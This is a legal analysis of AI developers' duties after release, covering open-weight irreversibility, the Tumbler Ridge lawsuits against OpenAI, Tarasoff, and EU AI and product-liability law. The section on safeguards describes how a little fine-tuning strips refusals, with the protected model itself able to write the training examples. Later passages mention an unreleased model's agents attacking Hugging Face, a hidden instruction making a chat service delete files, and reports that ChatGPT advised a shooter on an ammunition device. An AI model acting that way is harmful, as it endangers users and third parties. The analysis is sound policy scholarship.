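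A ban in the terms of use does not protect the developer, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think a court could even treat it as evidence that the developer foresaw the misuse and accepted it. They are right that a clause nobody enforces prevents nothing. But a developer can foresee a crime without accepting it, and one that bans a use and also trains its model to refuse it has shown that it does not accept it. If the clause alone were enough to prove intent, a careful developer would do better to leave it out. It is fairer for courts to use the ban only to rebut a developer's claim that it never thought of such misuse, and to judge acceptance by what the developer then did or failed to do. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also think that experienced developers can hardly claim to have trusted that nobody would misuse their models.

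They advise providers to host their models instead of publishing the weights, because a host can monitor use, improve the safeguards and react quickly. Hosting also creates risks for the provider, which learns more about its users and has to meet the test at every request. The advice still holds, because a provider that uses its control properly will stay within the permitted risk, and far fewer people are likely to come to harm.

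Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that other experts may disagree, and they knew of no criminal proceedings against an AI provider. In a precedent from the early internet, however, a Munich court in 1998 gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because the internet provider's customers had been able to access child sexual abuse material. A higher court overturned the judgment, but according to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, no statute settled the law for providers until 2007.

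### Where the act ends and the omission begins

The study is mainly about releasing a model, which is a positive act, so the prosecutors and scholars did not need to ask whether the developer was a guarantor. Missing safeguards do not turn the release into an omission. Hefendehl discusses a manufacturer who gave his workers goat hair without disinfecting it first, and several of them died. The lecture notes classify the case as a negligent act because he handed out the hair. A developer that publishes a model without safeguards is in the same position.

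With a downloaded model, the developer's omission begins after the download. Suppose a user downloaded the model in March, the developer discovered a gap in its safeguards in June, and the user exploited that gap in October. The developer did nothing new in relation to that user after March. To punish its managers for staying silent in June, a prosecutor must show that they were guarantors, meaning that they had a legal duty to prevent the harm, and must name something they could have done that would have prevented it. In cases of deliberate abuse there is usually no such step, because a warning does not stop a user who intends the harm.

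When a provider hosts a model, most of its wrongdoing still consists of acts, because the service keeps producing images or answers. Omissions become important when the provider merely leaves something in place, such as images that users have stored on its servers. Under the rules that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues apply, the provider is not criminally liable for storing these images as long as it does not know about them, but once it does, it must remove or block them without delay. If a patient received dangerous advice before the provider corrected the model, failing to warn him is also an omission, even if the model now answers perfectly.

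Acts and omissions can be hard to separate. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that if a provider knows about the abuse and decides against countermeasures because they cost too much, its decision could be evidence of an act. That is plausible for a service that the provider deliberately keeps running, but less so for a developer that decides not to write to people who downloaded its weights, because that decision does not change what those people already have.

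### Safeguards that other people can remove

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the framework by Tse and colleagues for releasing the most capable open-weight models. The two organizations acknowledge that a developer can release a model's weights at any time but can never take them back. After release, the developer cannot monitor how people use the model or block those who abuse it. These admissions are especially credible because Z.ai earns part of its income from such models.

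The safeguards do not reliably survive either. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo this. An attacker can get the protected model to write those examples. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model have been little more successful. In one experiment that Tse and colleagues cite, training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated such methods. Ordinary fine-tuning with harmless data can also weaken the refusals, as happened when the small firm trained the Munich company's model on medical conversations.

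One skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for people with no technical ability to download. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess the most dangerous version that a capable group could make from the weights, not just the version they release. Before release, a developer should attack its own model with fine-tuning to see how dangerous it can become. It should also set a lower threshold for dangerous abilities than it would if it planned to host the model.

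Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a model in the green zone if modified versions would also pose only acceptable risks. In the yellow zone, it should release the model in stages, give access only to vetted researchers, or host the model while it considers publishing the weights. It should not release a model in the red zone. If a published model turns out to belong there, the developer can no longer withdraw it, and they can only recommend measures by everyone else involved, such as platforms and the businesses that run copies.

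Keeping dangerous material out of the training data protects for longer than most safeguards do, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. The protection is still incomplete, since a user can supply the missing information in a request or through a search tool. Tse and colleagues also concede that researchers cannot yet measure reliably how long a safeguard will last.

Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3 in stages. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. It delayed the weights because the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws had grown faster than the company expected. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests how well models can attack real vulnerabilities, compared with 24.4 for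 GLM-5.2. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public it could not control how people changed or used the model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

Tse and colleagues present this release as an example of good practice, which is unsurprising, since Z.ai wrote the framework with them. Cornelißen says outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved. He also does not think the release made things much easier for attackers, because anyone with the hardware to run the model could have afforded a subscription to a commercial one. But, as he partly recognises, the provider of a commercial model can refuse a request or close the account, and nobody can do either once the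 model runs on an attacker's own machines.

The improved model has the same base as GLM-5.2, so the whole gain came from later training. A model's abilities at release are therefore a poor measure of what others with enough money can make of it, which supports the advice that developers test for the worst version others could make.

### Does irreversibility weaken the duty or bring it forward?

A developer of open weights can rightly argue that it owes little after release, because it cannot monitor, correct or switch off the copies, and the law does not require the impossible. Criminal law cannot punish a manager for failing to recall files that nobody can recall, just as it cannot punish a non-swimmer for not swimming out to a drowning person. Schünemann would probably deny any duty after release, since in his early view the duty ended when the producer gave up control. But a developer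 that can still warn people has some influence left and should use it.

However, this argument does not cover the decision to release. The law does not blame someone who lights a firework for failing to stop it in the air. It can blame him for lighting it next to a crowd, and it expects him to look around more carefully beforehand because he cannot stop the firework once it is lit. The same reasoning applies to a model. If a fault would do harm for a few days in a hosted model but for years in published weights, publishing the weights is more dangerous, and the developer must test more, hold back more or choose a different form of release.

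This follows from ordinary negligence law without any new rule. A developer that gives up the ability to make the updates Ibold expects after release has to make up for that beforehand. An irreversible release therefore weakens the developer's duty after release and strengthens its duty before it.

The developer's duty before release also includes preparing ways to act afterwards. It can ask people for an email address when they download the weights, choose an archive that permits removal, and require in the licence that users pass on warnings. These steps take little effort and help the developer fulfil its later duty in practice. They are not always reasonable, because some people use open models precisely to work offline or without identifying themselves to a company, and a small research model hardly justifies a register of its users. But a developer that released a model with dangerous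 abilities and arranged no way to reach its users would have difficulty explaining why.

One objection is that this arrangement rewards developers for giving up control. Suppose two companies find the same fault in their models six months after release. The company that hosts its model must block the dangerous answers immediately or face prosecution for each further injury, while the company that released its weights fulfills its duty by posting a warning. A cautious lawyer might then advise every company to publish its weights to avoid the stricter duty.

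That advice would often be bad. Careless publication is a positive act, so a prosecutor need not prove that the managers were guarantors, and the managers cannot ask for the lower sentence that section 13 allows for omissions. They can also still be charged over injuries that happen long after publication, when they can no longer prevent them.

The law also does not let people escape a duty by making themselves unable to perform it. German lawyers call this problem *omissio libera in causa*, and Weber includes it among those that students should recognise. A typical case would be a crossing keeper who gets too drunk on duty to lower the gate. His drunkenness does not excuse him, because he should have stayed sober. Similarly, a company that discovers a fault in its hosted model, then publishes the weights and closes the service, could not plead that it had lost control, because it already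 knew of the danger when it published.

The objection still has some force in one situation, where the developer took every reasonable precaution and the danger was not recognisable at the time of release. The developer then fulfilled its earlier duty, and its later one is weak. Old copies may go on harming people without anyone at the developer being liable. Criminal law should accept this, because otherwise it would punish managers for something they could neither foresee nor stop. Strict liability for publishing the most dangerous models would remove the advantage without treating anyone as a criminal.

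A developer can also give up control of a model for reasons other than evading a duty. Tse and colleagues point out that open weights let hospitals and other institutions keep sensitive data on their own premises, and let defenders study a model and adapt it to protect their systems. Those benefits count when a court decides whether the release was a permitted risk, but they count for less if the developer could have provided most of them through a staged release or access for approved users.

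### One fault, found six months after release

Suppose the Munich company releases its model on 2 March, both as a chat service and as downloadable weights. On 2 September a hospital reports the case of the man who bled internally after the chat service approved a painkiller alongside his blood thinner. By 4 September the company's engineers have reproduced the error, which appears only late in long conversations and also affects the downloadable version. Assume for now that a careful developer's tests would not have revealed the error in March.

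For the chat service, the company can block questions about combining medicines by 4 September. A court might expect the block on 2 September, because it takes so little effort and the managers in the leather spray case were not allowed to wait until they understood the cause. Over the following days the company should search its logs for similar answers, as far as data protection law permits, and write to the people who received them. On 25 September a corrected model replaces the old one. If the company's managers had left the service unchanged until then, each dangerous answer after 4 September would have been a new act, committed with knowledge of the danger.

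The company cannot block anything in the downloaded copies. On 4 September it can take the faulty file off its page and put a warning there. By the next day it can write to the hosting companies and app businesses it knows, and ask the platform to add a warning to the versions that others have made. It publishes corrected weights on 25 September, and one health app installs them three days later. Another app, whose operator has never heard of the warning, keeps using an old copy under a different name. On 20 October a patient using that app follows its advice and suffers severe bleeding.

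The managers are not liable for this injury, because they did everything they could and the release was lawful. The result would be different if they had corrected the chat service but said nothing about the weights. They would have known of the danger for more than six weeks, and a court that considers them guarantors despite the careful release would have to ask what a public warning might have achieved. Their position would be even worse if the app's operator had downloaded the faulty file from the company's own page on 10 September. By then they knew what was in it, and leaving it there would have meant distributing another dangerous copy.

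If the Munich company's competitors all tested long conversations before release and it did not, its release on 2 March was careless in both forms. In the chat service, the block on 4 September prevents most of the later injuries, so the managers have to answer mainly for the earlier ones. The downloadable version is still injuring people on 20 October because of the same carelessness, despite all the warnings. The managers could then face a charge of negligent bodily injury for the March release, although by October they could do nothing more.

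## When a provider learns that a particular user is dangerous

A company with millions of users can expect a few of them to commit violent crimes, but this general knowledge rarely obliges it to do anything about a particular user. It may have a duty to act when its staff read a user's conversations and conclude that the user is about to hurt somebody. The leading authority is a California judgment about a psychotherapist, and a man whose wife died in a Canadian school shooting now wants a court to apply it to OpenAI.

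### The therapist's duty in California

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist asked the campus police to detain Poddar for observation at a hospital. The officers found him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

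Her parents sued, and the California Supreme Court decided *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* in 1976. The court started from the usual rule that nobody has to control another person's conduct or warn others about it. The rule has an exception for a defendant who has a special relationship with the dangerous person or with the victim, and the court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient is enough. A therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The court did not extend this duty to the campus police, who knew of the threat and had briefly held Poddar but had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff.

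Besides showing that the defendant recognised or should have recognised a danger, a plaintiff must therefore show a special relationship and a failure to take reasonable steps that would have prevented the harm. In 1980 the same court added that the victim must be identifiable. A young offender had said that he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if he were free. The county let him go home on leave, and within a day he killed a boy. The court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because he had not threatened any particular child.

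California wrote the therapist's duty into a statute in 1985. Since a 2013 amendment, therapists can fulfil it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police (Lior, 2026, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*). Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, writes that 29 American states now impose a duty to warn or protect, and another 17 allow therapists to disclose a threat but do not require them to.

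### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then considered whether she had broken the usage rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, so they did not report her. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it did not discover her second account until after her name became public.

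The plaintiffs agree with OpenAI about the flag, the review and the ban, but not about what the reviewers concluded. According to McIntyre (2026), *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, they claim that two employees considered the user a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that the company's leaders rejected the recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

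O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for going to the police, since a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. Under the new criteria, it would report the June 2025 account. The letter dates this work to "several months ago", but Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when journalists asked exactly when the changes took effect. The date could matter in court because American federal courts do not let plaintiffs use improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, but that rule would not cover a change made before the shooting. If the change did come before the shooting, the plaintiffs could also ask why OpenAI had not applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Canada's AI minister later said OpenAI would review earlier cases, but the company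 did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. By November, 41 lawsuits were before a federal court in California, with plaintiffs including bereaved families, survivors, the province and the school district. According to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), the province's premier said that 30 suits by witnesses followed OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation. OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. The families answered that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and that under British Columbia's wrongful-death rules some of them could recover little more than funeral costs.

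On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers conversations with chatbots. On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of most of the chat logs, but she has not ruled on whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the Canadian police are still investigating the shooting.

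The suits concern more than the failure to report. Corley said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. *Mother Jones* has reported that the chatbot praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company says ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

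If ChatGPT did help her prepare, the plaintiffs do not need *Tarasoff* for that part of their case, because helping her was an act that made matters worse. The refusals are a good defense to that claim. They are a weaker defense to the claim that OpenAI should have reported her, since a careful company might want to look at a user its system has refused hundreds of times. But refusals are automatic, so they do not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about her.

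### How far the comparison with therapists holds

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor the chatbot is a licensed psychotherapist. That is a good answer to a claim under the 1985 statute, but *Tarasoff* rested on a general rule about special relationships, of which therapy is only one example. A harder problem for Stacey is that the campus police knew about Poddar and still owed Tarasoff no duty. He has to show that exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot creates a closer relationship than briefly holding someone in custody. This would be easier with an app sold as a companion or counsellor than with a general-purpose assistant.

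Therapists are trained to judge who is dangerous, and even they often get it wrong. *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026) argues that content reviewers are not clinicians and would make many mistakes. This is a strong reason not to hold a company liable for every danger it should have spotted, because there is no profession of chat reviewers whose standards a court could apply. It is a weaker defence if reviewers did spot the danger and their superiors overruled them. A court would then have to decide whether the superiors had good reasons.

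OpenAI's best argument, which its motion stresses, is that a therapist's duty arises from a serious threat against a "readily identifiable person". If Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence without saying whom she wanted to shoot, the 1980 case suggests that OpenAI had nobody to warn. But requiring an identifiable victim makes much less sense for a duty to report to the police than for a duty to warn victims, because the police do not need the victim's name if they have the user's. Lior notes that some courts have asked only whether the harm was foreseeable.

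The greatest difference is scale. A therapist sees dozens of patients, whereas ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. Suppose a service has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning a killing. A program that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag about 100,000 harmless people. If human reviewers clear 99 per cent of those, the police will still receive about 1,000 mistaken reports alongside the 99 correct ones. Some of the people wrongly reported will be novelists, and others will be people in distress who are then visited by armed police.

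Therapists owe their patients strict confidentiality, while AI companies in the United States work under much looser rules. This gap in privacy law does not mean that chatbot users expect less privacy, and many tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. That weakens Lior's argument that the looser rules make it easier to require AI companies to report dangerous users. One of the judges who dissented in *Tarasoff* feared that the duty would keep dangerous patients away from treatment and so lead to more violence. A chatbot that recommends professional help 500 times may also do some good, but not for someone who has stopped using it for fear of the police.

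### Whether the law should require a report

Supporters of a legal duty object most to companies setting their own thresholds for reporting users. Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, points out that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and that health professionals must report some dangerous patients. AI companies decide for themselves whether to report a user and face no penalty for deciding badly. Lior favours a narrower duty that would begin only after a system has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the case. At first, it would cover only the most serious and credible threats.

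The main arguments against a duty are that it would encourage false alarms and surveillance. A company that could be liable for every missed killer would report anyone who seemed remotely suspicious, because a mistaken report would do it almost no harm. It would also have a reason to read more conversations, and governments could misuse what it passed on. Limiting the duty to cases that a human has reviewed and found credible would answer much of this objection, particularly if the reports do not go straight to a local police station. After the shooting, Canadian ministers and OpenAI reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations first. Those experts, rather than a company that may fear for its reputation, would then decide whether to alert the police.

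Canada's government has so far proposed a milder rule. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced in June, would require operators of chatbot services to act responsibly, including by taking measures to ensure intervention in crises. These cover violence as well as self-harm and suicide, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, complained that the bill did not require companies to report violent content to the police. According to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026), the responsible minister told her that guidelines would deal with reporting. In September the province also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code.

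### Liability after notice in Europe

European law has long covered companies that learn of other people's wrongdoing on their servers. Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service is not liable for illegal content that users store on it as long as it does not know about that content. Once it knows, it keeps this protection only if it quickly removes or blocks the content. It does not lose the protection merely by knowing that some of its users break the law. A host that does lose the protection is liable only if a claimant can find a ground for liability in national law.

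Feng, in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, thinks this rule does not apply directly to what a chatbot writes, because the user neither supplied the text nor asked the company to store it. Feng proposes building a similar rule from German tort law for outputs that infringe copyright or personality rights, such as false statements about a person. The provider would be liable only if it negligently failed to prevent an infringement after learning of it. In an earlier case about a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, the Bundesgerichtshof likewise made the company's duty depend on notice from the person affected. A regional court in Kiel was stricter, holding the operator of an online portal responsible without any notice after the portal automatically published false information about a business. Feng objects that operators would then have to check every output.

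Feng divides the duties according to who can control the outputs. A company that offers a finished AI system to the public must act on notices from injured people and trusted organisations, and must block the same output and very similar ones in future. If its service carries a special risk, it may have to look for infringements itself. Feng's example is a Chinese case about a platform where users trained and shared small add-on models that reliably drew the character Ultraman. A company that only supplies a model to businesses, or publishes it as open source, would normally have no such duties, even if an injured person notified it. The businesses know what they use the model for and can install filters, while the developer of an open-source model no longer controls it.

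This division is sensible, but calling the provider's fault an omission is questionable, since each new answer is an act of the company, like each later sale in the leather spray case. Feng calls it an omission because the system, not the provider, produces the text. Negligence law could reach most of the same results without that label, since a provider that could not have foreseen a particular false statement was not careless in letting it through.

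Feng's model also does not carry over easily to violent users. If someone complains about a false statement, the provider can solve the problem by blocking the statement in its own product. If a provider learns of a planned shooting, it can close the account, as OpenAI did, but the danger will remain. Only a report to someone outside the company helps, and Article 18 of the Digital Services Act has a separate rule for this. A hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. A suspicion that such a crime is likely is enough, so the threshold is lower than the one OpenAI applied in June 2025. It is unsettled whether a chatbot is a hosting service under this rule. Feng's objection concerns the chatbot's answers and has less force for messages that users write and the company stores in their chat history.

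### The German duty to report planned crimes

German criminal law also requires anyone who credibly learns that someone is planning one of a list of serious crimes to tell the authorities or the threatened person while there is still time to prevent it. The list, in § 138 of the Criminal Code, includes murder, manslaughter, robbery, hostage-taking and arson, but not ordinary bodily injury or fraud. The penalty is up to five years in prison or a fine, or up to one year if the person was only reckless in not reporting. Even a therapist must report a planned murder. Like the offence of failing to rescue, § 138 punishes the failure to report and does not make the person who stayed silent responsible for a resulting death.

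Suppose a reviewer at the Munich company reads that a user has bought a rifle and intends to shoot his former colleagues on Friday. The reviewer, not the company, has the duty to report this. If the user only writes violent stories, there is no credible plan, so the reviewer has no duty to report. The June 2025 conversations, as OpenAI describes them, would probably not have met this test either. German law thus requires more certainty than OpenAI's present criteria, under which OpenAI would have reported the account.

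A manager who ignores the reviewer's warning would be guilty of the killing itself only if he were a guarantor. That would be hard to show, as with the innkeeper, because the user decides freely to kill. But if the company had carelessly allowed its model to help with the plan, prosecutors could argue that this earlier conduct obliged the managers to act.

### Choosing not to look

A company may prefer not to learn that a user is dangerous if it becomes liable only once it knows. Not knowing avoids liability under § 138, because someone who never reads the conversations does not learn of any plan. It also largely avoids liability under the hosting rules, since the Digital Services Act does not require services to monitor everything their users do. Article 7 removes one reason for not looking, because a host does not lose its protection merely by searching for illegal content voluntarily and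 in good faith, though it must still act on what it finds.

Negligence law is stricter, because it also covers what the defendant should have known. Jonathan Gavalas, a man in Florida, took his own life in October 2025 after forming what his father's complaint against Google describes as a romantic attachment to the company's Gemini chatbot. The complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. If a duty arose only after human review, as Lior proposes, a company could avoid it by employing no reviewers. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness. They could treat a company as having reviewed a conversation if its systems raised alarms so serious or so frequent that a careful company would have had someone read it. Feng would similarly treat a provider as knowing about an infringement that is obvious from the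 circumstances.

A provider that doesn't monitor its users is harder to hold liable on this basis, because it may never learn that a particular user is dangerous. The stronger claim against it is that running a chatbot for millions of people without monitoring is itself negligent, whoever the dangerous user turns out to be. Filters and account bans cost a hosted service little, and its competitors use them.

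None of this much affects a developer whose weights run on other people's machines, because it never sees the conversations. Feng's proposal exempts such developers, and the Canadian bill puts its duties on whoever operates a chatbot service, not on whoever trained the model. A business that runs the model as a public service may see the warning signs. If Van Rootselaar had used a model on her own computer, no company would have flagged or reviewed her conversations, and there would have been no decision to dispute.

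The developer might still learn of a dangerous user by chance, for instance if the user describes his plans while asking for technical help in its forum. A developer in Germany would then have to report a planned murder like anyone else. But a court could hardly treat the publication of weights as a way to avoid learning about a particular user, because the model had no such user when the weights were published. The court would have to judge the decision to publish instead.

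## Duties after release in European Union law

Two European statutes apply to AI models after release, whether or not anyone is a guarantor. The AI Act, which has applied in stages since February 2025, sets duties that authorities can enforce with fines. The new Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products and covers products released from 9 December 2026.

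### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The AI Act calls a model's developer its "provider". The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the main duties that Article 53 gives all providers of general-purpose AI models. They must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also tell businesses that build the model into their own systems what the model can and cannot do. They must keep this information and the technical documentation up to date.

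Article 53 does not require a developer to monitor, correct or withdraw its model. Only the duty to keep businesses informed resembles a duty to warn. If the Munich company discovers that its model approves dangerous combinations of medicines late in long conversations, the owner of a health app needs to know about this limitation. The company should therefore add it to the information it gives such businesses, but patients have no right to that information.

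### Models with systemic risk

Developers of the most capable models have stricter duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk. Such a risk comes from a model's advanced capabilities, affects the EU market on a large scale (for example by harming public health or security) and can spread through the many products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must then notify the Commission.

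Under the additional duties in *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Providers should do most of the evaluation before release, but their other duties continue afterwards. Under *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, they should keep assessing and reducing the risks throughout the model's life, including by monitoring it on the market. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to someone's health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

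If the Munich company's model posed a systemic risk, Article 55 would require the company to report that a man bled internally after following the model's advice. It would not require a report of the same injury if the model fell below the systemic-risk threshold.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes the Act's duties in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The code gives a company two days to make its first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health.

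The code also suggests ways to monitor a model without logs, such as watching public forums and software repositories, so developers of open-weight models can monitor theirs too. A developer's duty to protect the weights from theft ends when it publishes them.

These duties all concern models on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before release. It is therefore doubtful whether OpenAI owed these duties for the unreleased model whose agents attacked Hugging Face, although Article 55 also mentions systemic risks that arise during development.

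### The open-source exemption

Article 53 exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing the technical documentation and the information for businesses that build on the model, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of the training content. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, which lets anyone study the model and makes formal documentation less useful.

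This reasoning is sound on the day of release but weaker six months later, when the developer may know about a fault in the weights that nobody else has found. The exemption removes the duty that comes closest to a warning, and it applies to the models whose users are hardest to reach. However, a German developer still has a duty to warn under tort law.

SAIG, a compliance website, notes that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Publishing a model makes up for missing information about it but does not make it less dangerous. The drafters also saw that publication is hard to reverse, which is a reason to bring the duty forward. Recital 112, in the statute's preamble, explains that early notification matters especially for models that a company plans to release as open source, because the measures needed to comply may be harder to take after release.

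A developer can also lose the exemption through its licence. Z.ai requires very large companies to pass a security review before they offer GLM-5.3 as a service. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a licence does not qualify if it has restrictions that apply above a certain number of users, and a restriction based on turnover, such as Z.ai's, looks similar. A developer that uses its licence to keep some influence over the biggest hosts may therefore have to produce the documentation that the exemption would have waived.

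### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

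In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI regulation. The law firm Cooley explains that the amendments left the duties for general-purpose models and the start of enforcement unchanged. They also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. So the AI Office would supervise the Munich company's own chat service, while a national authority would supervise the health app that runs the small firm's version.

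The amendments mainly delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or form part of medical devices. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must systematically collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. This is close to what German tort law calls active monitoring, except that the provider needs a written plan. The Act also requires the provider to immediately correct, disable or recall a system that no longer complies.

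Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and providers of systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. An app that recommends doses would probably be a medical device and could fall into the second group. If a type of system was lawfully on the market before the deadline, providers can keep selling it without the new duties until they significantly change its design. The amendments also give small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, more flexibility in how they monitor their systems.

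The amendments are stricter in one area. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers systems that can foreseeably be used for it without significant technical changes, if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent such use and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Systems already on the market are not exempt, so a provider in the position of Grok's would have to respond to reports as well as improve its next version. The ban may not cover published weights, which are arguably not an AI system until somebody adds software to run them.

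### Software as a product

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product, but in EU law, Article 4 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) now includes software in the definition of a product. The recitals explain that it doesn't matter whether people install the software or use it over the internet. They give AI systems as an example and treat the providers of these systems as manufacturers.

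Information is not a product, so the content of an e-book and "mere source code" remain outside the Directive. In 2021, under the old rules, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice was not a defective product. A reader had suffered a toxic reaction after following its advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when the article should have said minutes. A developer would have a weak argument that its chatbot's advice is like that article, because the recitals refer to software causing damage "through its execution", and a chatbot produces its advice by running.

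Published weights are harder to classify. They do nothing until other software loads them, and the recitals mention AI systems but not models. But weights determine what a system does, much as a compiled program does, and the Directive also covers intangible components. A model inside a health app should at least count as a component. If the model makes the app defective, a patient harmed by the defect can claim from the model's developer as well as from the app business.

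A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider, among other things, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that the chatbot can be wrong would not protect the developer. The developer also cannot rely on the model's unpredictability, since a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. A licence clause excluding all liability has no effect on the injured person.

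However, only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. As a company, Hugging Face could not use it after the attack on its computers. The Directive is also poorly suited to deliberate misuse, because its recitals limit reasonably foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital and a patient dies, the family would have to persuade a court that the public is entitled to expect models to refuse such requests.

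### Manufacturer's control and missing updates

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect is due to software, or to the lack of an update needed to maintain safety, and the cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. It also has control over components and modifications it authorises others to add or make.

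This rule matters because a product can become unsafe without changing. Suppose a chat service that manages its users' files is secure in January, but in June somebody publishes a hidden instruction that makes it delete those files. The company still runs the service, so a court can consider how safe it was in June. If the company could have fixed the weakness but did not, it cannot defend itself by arguing that the service was secure in January. It also cannot argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, because that defence applies only if the defect was undiscoverable for the whole time the company controlled the service.

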